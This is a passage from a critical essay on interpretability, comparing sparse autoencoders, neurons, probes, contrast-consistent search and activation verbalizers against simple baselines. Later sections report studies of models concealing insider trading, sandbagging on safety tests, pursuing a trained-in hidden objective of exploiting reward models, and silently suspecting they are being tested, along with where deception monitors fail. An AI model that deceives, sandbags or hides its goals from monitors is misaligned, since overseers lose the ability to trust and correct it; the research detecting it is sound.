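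But a structure can be a predictable result of training and still be real. The objection is strongest against the alignment itself and the broadcast results that may follow from it. It is weaker against the Spanish passages, because a general tendency for concepts to line up with words doesn't explain why the model relies on "Spanish" to name an author but not to continue the text. An untrained network would provide a useful baseline. Its J-lens vectors would also affect its output more than random directions do, simply because of how researchers compute them, so only effects beyond that baseline need further explanation.

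"Global workspace" is thus the least supported part of the announcement. The evidence fits Butlin's privileged set, and Nanda's "cognitive space" requires little more than that. Justifying "global workspace" would require showing that concepts compete to enter the J-space through some common mechanism, and Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't yet found what puts a concept there. Dehaene and Naccache suggest another test that bears on the error-awareness direction, which is whether the J-space contains the model's confidence and its detection of its own errors. Gurnee's team has since seen "damn" and words about failure appear there after the model failed to suppress a thought. Calling that self-monitoring would first require showing that it differs from low output probability.

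## Do sparse autoencoder features do better than probes and neurons?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from a model's activations, without words or labels, whereas the J-lens has directions only for tokens. Early SAEs on small models produced features for recognizable things such as DNA sequences and legal terms, and researchers have since trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Many hoped that these features would be the units the model computes with. If they are, SAEs have revealed a new kind of structure, but otherwise an SAE may be a compute-intensive way to get directions that a probe or a single neuron could have supplied.

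### How to train a sparse autoencoder

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. There are usually many more features than coordinates. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B, for example, may have 73,728 features for an activation with 2,304 coordinates. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of

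$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of many or strong features, and $\lambda$ sets how heavy the penalty is. (Newer designs often limit the number of active features directly.)

The idea comes from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. If so, an SAE that rebuilds activations accurately from a few directions might recover the network's own directions. But the penalty favors short descriptions whether or not they match those directions. Suppose an activation is $(3, 4)$ and the SAE could use the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first two together rebuild it with strengths 3 and 4, and the third rebuilds it alone with strength 5. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the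 penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favors the third direction. If the model really stores two separate concepts that often occur together in this proportion, the SAE will have merged them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAEs recover known features. They built artificial activations with 100 coordinates from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, one design (TopK) recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variance.

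In a more realistic version, some directions were far rarer than others. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. So the quality of an SAE's reconstruction is a poor guide to how many of the true features it has found. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike real concepts.

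### Detecting concepts that already have names

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so researchers have mostly tested SAEs on practical tasks. If the features are the model's own concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should work well when the data are too poor to fit thousands of probe weights. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they picked the features in Gemma 2 9B whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these SAE probes with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

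Their main comparison, the "quiver of arrows", is a test of incremental validity. For each task, the team picked whichever method did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. This is unsurprising when the baselines have so much data, but adding SAE probes also brought no average improvement in the hard settings, including tests with as few as two training examples or with one class making up 5% of the data. When the team randomly flipped some of the training labels, SAE probes did not beat logistic regression on average.

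SAE probes also tended to generalize worse to changed data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, so its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

An earlier Anthropic study had found SAE probes slightly ahead of ordinary ones, and the choice of baseline may explain the difference. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time. Letting them use each feature's maximum over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%. Adding a baseline that could also draw on the whole prompt, using learned attention weights, lowered it to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers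 found a strong baseline.

Other comparisons included steering. In late 2024, Usha Bhalla and colleagues had put the logit lens, the tuned lens, SAEs and probes through the same interventions, though on a limited set of tasks. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a much larger comparison. They took 500 concepts from a public list of SAE feature descriptions, which if anything should have favored SAEs, and had a language model write 144 training examples for each. The results below are averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models:

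| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering toward it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

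For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response with a zero on any of them scores zero. Since the lowest possible score above zero is 1, an average of 0.165 means that most responses steered with SAE features got a zero on at least one rating.

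The two SAE rows show that poor feature descriptions caused much of the failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues used the labeled examples to choose a feature, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words, without looking inside the model, gave 0.914. The artificial texts were evidently easy to sort by vocabulary, so even the scores near 0.94 are weak evidence about internal concepts. The linear probe detected concepts nearly as well as the best method but steered worse than the SAE features, so probes beat SAEs only on the detection half of the benchmark.

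Better feature selection can also improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that SAE features selected and labeled with a supervised procedure come close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. In the original comparison, LoRA averaged 0.615, far above the 0.165 for SAEs but still below prompting. The new result suggests that SAEs are more useful for steering than that comparison indicated. It gives less support to the idea that sparsity reveals the model's own units, because Jørgensen and Hansen also found that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering.

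Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that SAEs did worse than probes at detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. The task has a clear use in safety, and it included requests disguised by jailbreaks that the classifier had never seen. The researchers had expected a few SAE features to generalize better than a probe on the whole activation, because a probe has more room to learn accidental patterns. But the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

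The DeepMind team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, which let the probe use every feature at once. It scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar kinds of request, and 0.048 lower for new ones. The information the SAE left out therefore mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests, and a test on familiar data would hardly have revealed the loss. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, though it kept SAEs as one of its tools.

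Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect SAE might have failed this test. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that could be false however well an SAE works. Smith and colleagues similarly acknowledge that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model.

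A reader in the same discussion argued that the model may have its own concept that matches the human one in 98% of cases, and that an SAE that captured it perfectly would still lose to a probe trained on human labels. The reader suggested predicting the model's behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a fairer test of whether features are the model's own units, but it wouldn't help a company that needs to detect harmful requests as people define them.

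### Random networks and random features

Researchers also judge SAEs by how well people or language models can describe the features. In the usual automatic version, one language model writes a description from texts that activate a feature, and another uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. Heap and colleagues used this test to compare trained Pythia models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The scores largely overlapped for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but the random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower.

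A random network can score this well because its input is already regular. If the word "Tuesday" always enters the network as the same vector, random layers will scramble it in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still find a direction for "Tuesday" and a language model can describe it accurately. In a control, Heap's team removed this regularity by giving each occurrence of a word a new random vector, and the scores fell almost to chance.

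A high average score is therefore not evidence that training created the features. The trained network's features may still be meaningful, though, even if a random network gets a similar score. A feature for "Tuesday" in one SAE and a feature for sarcasm in another could both have descriptions that score 0.9. To look for such differences, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the deeper layers of trained networks, while features in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

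Entropy alone can't measure abstraction, because the control with fresh random vectors also had high entropy. A feature that both responds to many different tokens and has an accurate description would be better evidence of something learned.

Korznikov and colleagues left the model unchanged and randomized parts of the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that starting direction. This SAE did nearly as well as a normal one. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the normal one, and its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. In a test of editing facts, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan without changing the language spoken there, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

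But these features were much less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in so many dimensions would usually have a cosine much closer to zero, so the restricted SAE could still learn a lot.

In a stricter version, with directions completely frozen at random, the SAE explained only 58% of the variance and scored about 0.6 at editing. But it matched the normal SAE at detecting a concept with a single feature, with both scoring 0.70 at one sparsity setting. Among 73,728 random features, some will line up with sentiment or topic by chance, and the test picks the best one. The editing test is harder to pass by luck, though it also involves training a mask to choose which features to transfer. These results therefore discredit single-feature detection as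 evidence of learned features more than they discredit reconstruction or editing. Korznikov's team presents the work as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs.

### Looking for concepts that nobody has named

Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results mostly come from using SAEs for the wrong tasks, such as detecting harmful intent or steering a model toward a concept, where researchers already know which concept they want. An SAE can also help when researchers don't know what to look for. For example, it could reveal that a model predicting health outcomes relies on something nobody had thought to label, which a probe would miss because it needs labels to train on.

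Even the teams that reported negative results made discoveries of this kind. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe that outperformed the SAE had benefited indirectly from it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation feature could separate human writing from ChatGPT's, because the ChatGPT texts in their dataset more often ended with a period.

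They then checked whether they had needed an SAE. They ran their ordinary logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too was most active on punctuation. In another dataset, an SAE feature led them to sentences wrongly labeled as grammatical, and logistic regression also identified such errors. (The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of that dataset's labels.) On the mislabeled sentences, the SAE feature was considerably more accurate than the logistic regression, which had learned from the faulty labels. The two were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must have done worse on the rest.

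SAEs should also be compared with baselines when they are used for discovery. In Anthropic's auditing game, teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. SAEs initially seemed valuable for this, but Marks, who worked on the project, says that searching the training data by meaning proved to be a good baseline. He concludes that the task was easier than the researchers had realized. SAEs may still be valuable when auditors don't have access to the training data.

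Marks sees more value in using SAE features to correct a model when no suitable labels exist. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions partly from their gender, and the training data contain no examples that separate the two. A researcher who can read the descriptions of SAE features could still remove the features about gender. Marks and his co-authors did this, although deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task. He still thinks the approach could succeed on harder problems where no word list would help. This is plausible, but it needs to be demonstrated on such a problem.

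An SAE can lead researchers to good ideas even if its features aren't the model's own units. Similarly, sorting documents into clusters may reveal a pattern nobody had noticed, but no one concludes that the clusters existed in the writers' minds. Marks largely agrees with this view and says he already treated SAEs as a form of clustering with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms. Defending SAEs by what they help discover supports them as a new instrument, but it gives up, or at least sets aside, the larger claim that their features are the model's own units.

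### The return of single neurons

A neuron in a language model is one of the intermediate values inside an MLP. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition was the cause, researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could understand the neurons.

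Neurons may have lost to SAE features partly because of the way researchers compared them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier work on circuits had used the MLP's *output* as the baseline, after the model had already mixed its neurons' values together. They instead used the neurons themselves to find circuits in Llama 3.1 8B for matching verbs to subjects ("the parents are", "the parent is"). To score a circuit, they kept its units, replaced everything else with average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained:

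$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is the difference in score between the right and wrong verbs. If $m$ is 4 for the whole model, 0 with everything replaced, and 3.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9.

Circuits made of neurons were about one-hundredth the size of circuits made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora's team then changed how it estimated each unit's importance, using simplified derivatives much like those of the R-lens. With the new estimates, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, matching SAE features. SAE features had seemed better partly because researchers had not compared them with neurons, their closest competitor. Early research on grit had a similar omission.

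Individual neurons also affected reasoning. Arora and colleagues asked Llama to name the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced 257 important neurons. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of 50 similar questions. Selecting the 23 neurons by hand makes the circuit look tidier than it is, and changing the "state" group did not alter the model's top answer. The single neuron's effect is stronger evidence because it appeared across many questions.

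In November 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire extended the case for neurons to newer models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which a judge model used to distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the team ablated a neuron, substituting strong activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

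The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because random text rarely resembles the text that activates a neuron. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of the flagged passages will be ones where the neuron fired. A harder test would include related passages on which the neuron doesn't fire. The 73% is stronger evidence, since it depends on how the model uses the neuron's value.

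Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, draws a broader conclusion from Goodfire's work. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations as separate poles. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples, and that neurons acquire related meanings as they develop. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

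These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" all changed between 2023 and 2026. Cammarata acknowledges that his estimate depends on how researchers treat weak activations and what they count as one thing. That flexibility weakens the argument against superposition, because a researcher with enough imagination can connect almost any two meanings after the fact. Watching a neuron develop during training is better evidence, especially if the researcher predicts its next meaning.

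The small rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues measured is a sign that neurons differ from random directions. If someone rotated the neurons' values at random, the new coordinates would have a roughly normal distribution, and the weakest 92.2% of them would hold about 62% of the squared length. Removing that much would probably harm the model badly. The difference makes sense because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

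Being easy to describe is weaker evidence. When Korznikov's team froze an SAE's encoder at random values, so that random directions determined what activated each feature, about 30% of the features still had descriptions that scored above 0.7. A neuron's description is evidence that neurons are special only if it scores better than descriptions of random mixtures of neurons.

If neurons are as sparse and as effective as SAE features, SAE features aren't needed as a new unit for explaining what an MLP computes. They could still be useful in the residual stream, where no nonlinear function acts on individual coordinates. To show that SAE features are more than a new description of neurons, researchers would have to find that adding them to a baseline of neurons improves predictions of the model's behavior, or allows changes to it that neurons do not.

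## Do readings of a model's internal state say more than its text?

Researchers often use names such as "belief", "truth" or "deception" for readings of a model's internal activations. But such a reading may only repeat something already in the prompt, the answer or the output probabilities. A model calculates its activations from the text and its own weights, so any information in them that a careful reader couldn't work out from the text must come from the weights. For example, the weights may encode a fact that the reader doesn't know. To justify a name, researchers have to show that they can detect what it names more accurately with the activations than with only the text and outputs.

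### Looking for beliefs without labels

A probe trained on human labels is little help when people don't know the right answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They expected few features inside a model other than truth to follow this rule.

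CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. It then trains a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, by minimizing the average of

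$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes hedging. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. Two probabilities of 0.5 add up to 1 but give a loss of 0.25 because of the hedging. The loss is zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was good evidence that CCS wasn't just copying the output, though only for that model, because the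 misleading prompt had little effect on the accuracy of most of the others.

The loss function mattered much less than the contrast pairs. A simpler method takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) cites a calculation by Emmons that this method was about 97 to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. Principal components are a standard statistical tool and have no connection with logic. Suppose the truth of the answer moves the difference by 2 units either way along one axis, and some other attribute of the question moves it by 3 units either way along a second axis. The variances are 4 and 9, so the top component follows the other attribute instead of truth.

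Farquhar's team proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth either. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss on every question if it outputs 1 and 0 when the feature is present, and 0 and 1 when it is absent. They also proved that a CCS probe can be converted into one that gives any chosen set of answers by replacing $p$ with $1-p$ wherever the answer should change. The new probe has the same loss if a small correction is made so that the loss is symmetric. These proofs don't establish that a linear probe can represent every such feature, or that training would find it.

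The experiments showed that training finds some of them. Farquhar and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, about the sentiment of film reviews and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The label-free methods had classified the reviews well without the added words, but with them accuracy fell to 50%. The principal component sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did CCS in many of its 50 training runs. Both members of a contrast pair contain the same added word, so if the word had only shifted the activations, the shift would have largely cancelled out. The word must also have changed how the activations responded to "positive" and "negative".

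In a more realistic experiment, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of each review, and the methods learned her opinion. When the prompt described only Alice's general views, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the questions those views affected. An auditor could have reported either result as the model's hidden belief, although it came from the prompt. Plots of the activations showed that the true sentiment was still there, with positive and negative reviews in separate groups within each of Alice's opinions, but the methods could not identify which grouping was the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, and CCS then relies on the assumption that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

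Training a probe on labeled statements doesn't fully solve this. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS and a probe trained on labeled statements, and found that both failed to generalize in basic ways, such as to negated statements. A probe that detects whether people often write something would fail in the same way. It would classify "Paris is in France" as true, but would miss "Paris is not in Spain", which is also true but rarely written.

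### What error probes add to output confidence

Predicting whether an answer is wrong is a more modest goal than reading beliefs, and the obvious baseline is the model's output confidence. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that confidence detected errors better than activation probes in six of seven models above 410 million parameters. The probe's AUROC was 0.157 lower than confidence's in one model and 0.087 lower in another. However, the probe could be used before the model had produced any text. The comparison tested each signal alone, and a probe that is weaker than confidence could still improve predictions when combined with it.

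*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares a probe of a model's hidden states with a classifier that saw only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as its length and how often the model backtracked. The probe predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.81 in both a 4-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model, while the classifier reached 0.78 and 0.77. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the predictions, so the probe did contain information those features lacked. However, its lead over the text classifier was smaller than the margin the researchers had set.

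The gain from adding hidden states can depend considerably on how much text the baseline includes. In the multiple-choice experiments of Li and colleagues, hidden states first seemed to add 0.060 to the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. That baseline included the text of the option Llama chose but not the explanation it wrote. When the researchers added the explanation, the gain fell to 0.039, so about a third of the apparent internal information was available in the text. The gain for a Qwen model, which usually gave only a letter, hardly changed. When the researchers removed the token probabilities and repeated samples from the baseline, the hidden states seemed to add more, although the combined predictions got worse.

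Mishra and colleagues report that adding hidden states raised the AUROC of their combined baseline from 0.705 to 0.772, though the interval for the gain just includes zero. But their entropy classifier alone reached 0.727. Compared with that classifier, the gain is 0.045 instead of 0.067, so part of the larger gain was due to a weak baseline.

Whether probes or output confidence perform better can also depend on the score. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares them on the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, and on calibration error, which measures how far those probabilities are from the observed frequencies. After the researchers recalibrated every signal, a linear probe had the best Brier score, while output confidence generally had the lower calibration error. A company that needs a good ranking to send the riskiest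 answers to a human reviewer could reasonably choose a different signal from one that needs good calibration to show users a percentage.

Probes would be most valuable for catching errors that the model makes confidently, but the evidence that they can do this is discouraging. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers that draw on associations the model has learned about the subject from false answers that don't. Naming a country's largest city as its capital would be an error of the first kind. Current methods were significantly worse at detecting errors of this kind. The paper's explanation is that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, and a model can recall real associations and still be wrong.

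### Deception probes against a monitor that reads

Some of the best-looking results for any probe come from detecting deception. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on scenarios such as Llama 3.3 70B concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. But someone reading the conversation could often have seen the deception too. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), the probe's developers acknowledged this, and the probe also partly responded to scenarios that were merely about deception.

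Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) therefore score a probe by how much it helps a monitor that can already read the text. They run the monitor twice, once with only the text and once with the probe's scores as well, and call the difference the black-to-white boost:

$$\text{boost} = \text{Perf}(\text{text} + \text{probe scores}) - \text{Perf}(\text{text})$$

This design applies Sechrest's incremental validity, with the conversation in place of the patient's file. If the text monitor already has an AUROC of 0.99, a probe with the same AUROC may provide no boost. The design also matches how a company would use a probe, since it would keep its text monitor running.

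Denamganaï describes the boost as weak, and as negative on the one dataset where the visible text was enough to tell whether the statements were true. Adding the scores can make a monitor less accurate because it has to weigh them against the text, and it may give a noisy score too much weight. Other direct comparisons have mixed results. *Telling FIBS* (2026) lists several tasks on which probes matched or beat text-only monitors, but also a study in which access to internals didn't help an AI agent audit other models.

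In a lie-detection contest held in July 2026, access to the suspect model's internals raised a detector's average AUROC from 0.926 to 0.945. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the contest, built the text-only version around a small judge model. The judge answered the user's question itself, rewrote the suspect model's reply as a list of claims, and then decided whether the reply was deceptive. The 0.019 gain is an average over six combinations of model and dataset, and in one of them the extra access made the results worse.

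Even this may overstate what the activations contributed. EleutherAI made two additions to the text-only detector. First, it asked the suspect model whether its reply had been honest and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The contest counted this as internal access, although these are output probabilities. Second, it used a linear probe, but only on transcripts that involved tools and contained no claim the judge could check. The organizers' three baseline probes for this track averaged between 0.565 and 0.644, while their simple text judge averaged 0.758. Each of the five linear probes that EleutherAI tested gave significantly reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset, rating honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

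The contest probably favored text monitors, since most of the lies were factual claims that the judge could check against its own knowledge. EleutherAI expects such checks to work less well as the tested models' knowledge surpasses their judges'. FAR.AI's deception team argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that text monitors have structural limits, so detectors that read internals are more promising. This is a fair argument about what probes could do, but Denamganaï cites a study of seven kinds of lie in which every detector did worst on lies that the transcript couldn't reveal, where internal access should help most.

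Probes might do better if each one targeted a particular type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that a single universal probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception could have improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper bound that a real monitor would be unlikely to reach, because it depends on choosing the best probe for each type after seeing the results.

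### When a second model describes the activations

A probe outputs a number that someone has to interpret. Verbalization methods avoid this step by inserting an activation into a second language model, the verbalizer, which describes it or answers questions about it. Patchscopes does this without further training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer on questions about activations. With both methods, as with probes, the output may add nothing to what is already in the model's text. It may also reflect what the verbalizer learned in its own training rather than what is in the activation.

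Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if researchers can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They first repeated a common benchmark of questions about facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. They compared LIT and Patchscopes, two methods that read internal states, with a control in which an ordinary copy of the model received only the input text and the question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the control and LIT were both right 64% of the time on average, and Patchscopes 38%. For a second model, the control was right 68% of the time, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A good score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a method conveys privileged information.

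The verbalizer never saw the input text in these tests, but it may have learned nothing from the activations except what that text was. The team trained another model to reconstruct the input from one layer's activations, then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. This method matched or beat LIT on four of the six sets of questions.

A better test needs facts that the target model knows and the verbalizer doesn't. The team invented people, gave each a country, a favorite food and other details, and trained only the target model on their biographies. When the countries suited the people's names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. After the team shuffled the details among the people, it was right 3% of the time, so it had mostly been guessing from the names. When the names and details were both made up, Patchscopes and LIT scored zero on every question.

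When the team reversed the setup and taught the facts only to the verbalizer, the verbalizer gave many correct answers about people the target model had not been taught about. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers were luck. But LIT got 45% of the favorite foods right, which is hard to explain unless the verbalizer was drawing on the facts it had been taught.

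The zeros are harder to interpret. The verbalizer may have ignored what was in the activations, or the activations may have hardly contained the facts. In a related experiment, a linear probe trained directly on the target's activations was right only 18 to 38% of the time, which suggests that the facts were hard to extract by any method. Verbalizers can sometimes do better. Denamganaï describes verbalizers trained to answer arbitrary questions, called "activation oracles", that recovered secrets researchers had trained into a model but that never appeared in its conversations.

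### Natural language autoencoders

Questions can also put ideas into a verbalizer's answers. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the verbalizer has been handed a plausible answer. In May 2026 a team at Anthropic published a method without questions, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modules that both begin as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs $z$, and the activation reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into an activation $\hat h$. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

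$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the team starts with ordinary supervised training. Claude reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor recovers the activation well, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. This raises the FVE to 0.6 to 0.8. Apart from a penalty that keeps the writing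 close to what it was at the start of this stage, nothing in the stage rewards a description for being readable or true.

The most practical test was a version of Anthropic's auditing game in which an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's hidden objective was to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. It had learned about these biases from documents describing a fictional Oxford paper. The agent succeeded if it traced the model's odd behavior to this knowledge. Agents with an NLA succeeded more often than the baselines, even without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. Noqta, a technology site, puts the success rates at 12 to 15% with NLAs and under 3% without. NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data. But agents that could search only the pretraining documents, which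 included those about the fictional paper, did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help.

This is an improvement over other tools, although most of the audits still failed. But the information may not have come from the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained the fictional paper, and an activation about chocolate in a recipe (one of the biases) might have been enough to make it produce what it had learned from the paper. The experiments with invented people show that this can happen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result to mean that training led the NLA to bring out what the audited model had learned, which is all an auditor needs. They also found that NLAs trained on a later layer named individual biases but did not mention reward models. All of these NLAs began with the same learned information, so the difference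 suggests that the activations matter. A more direct check would be to give the same verbalizer activations from the model before it learned about the biases.

The team also used NLAs to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. NLA descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. They also did so in two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. But the evaluations may simply read like tests, in which case a verbalizer that had recovered the gist of the text would mention a test whatever the model suspected. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure, but that fits both explanations.

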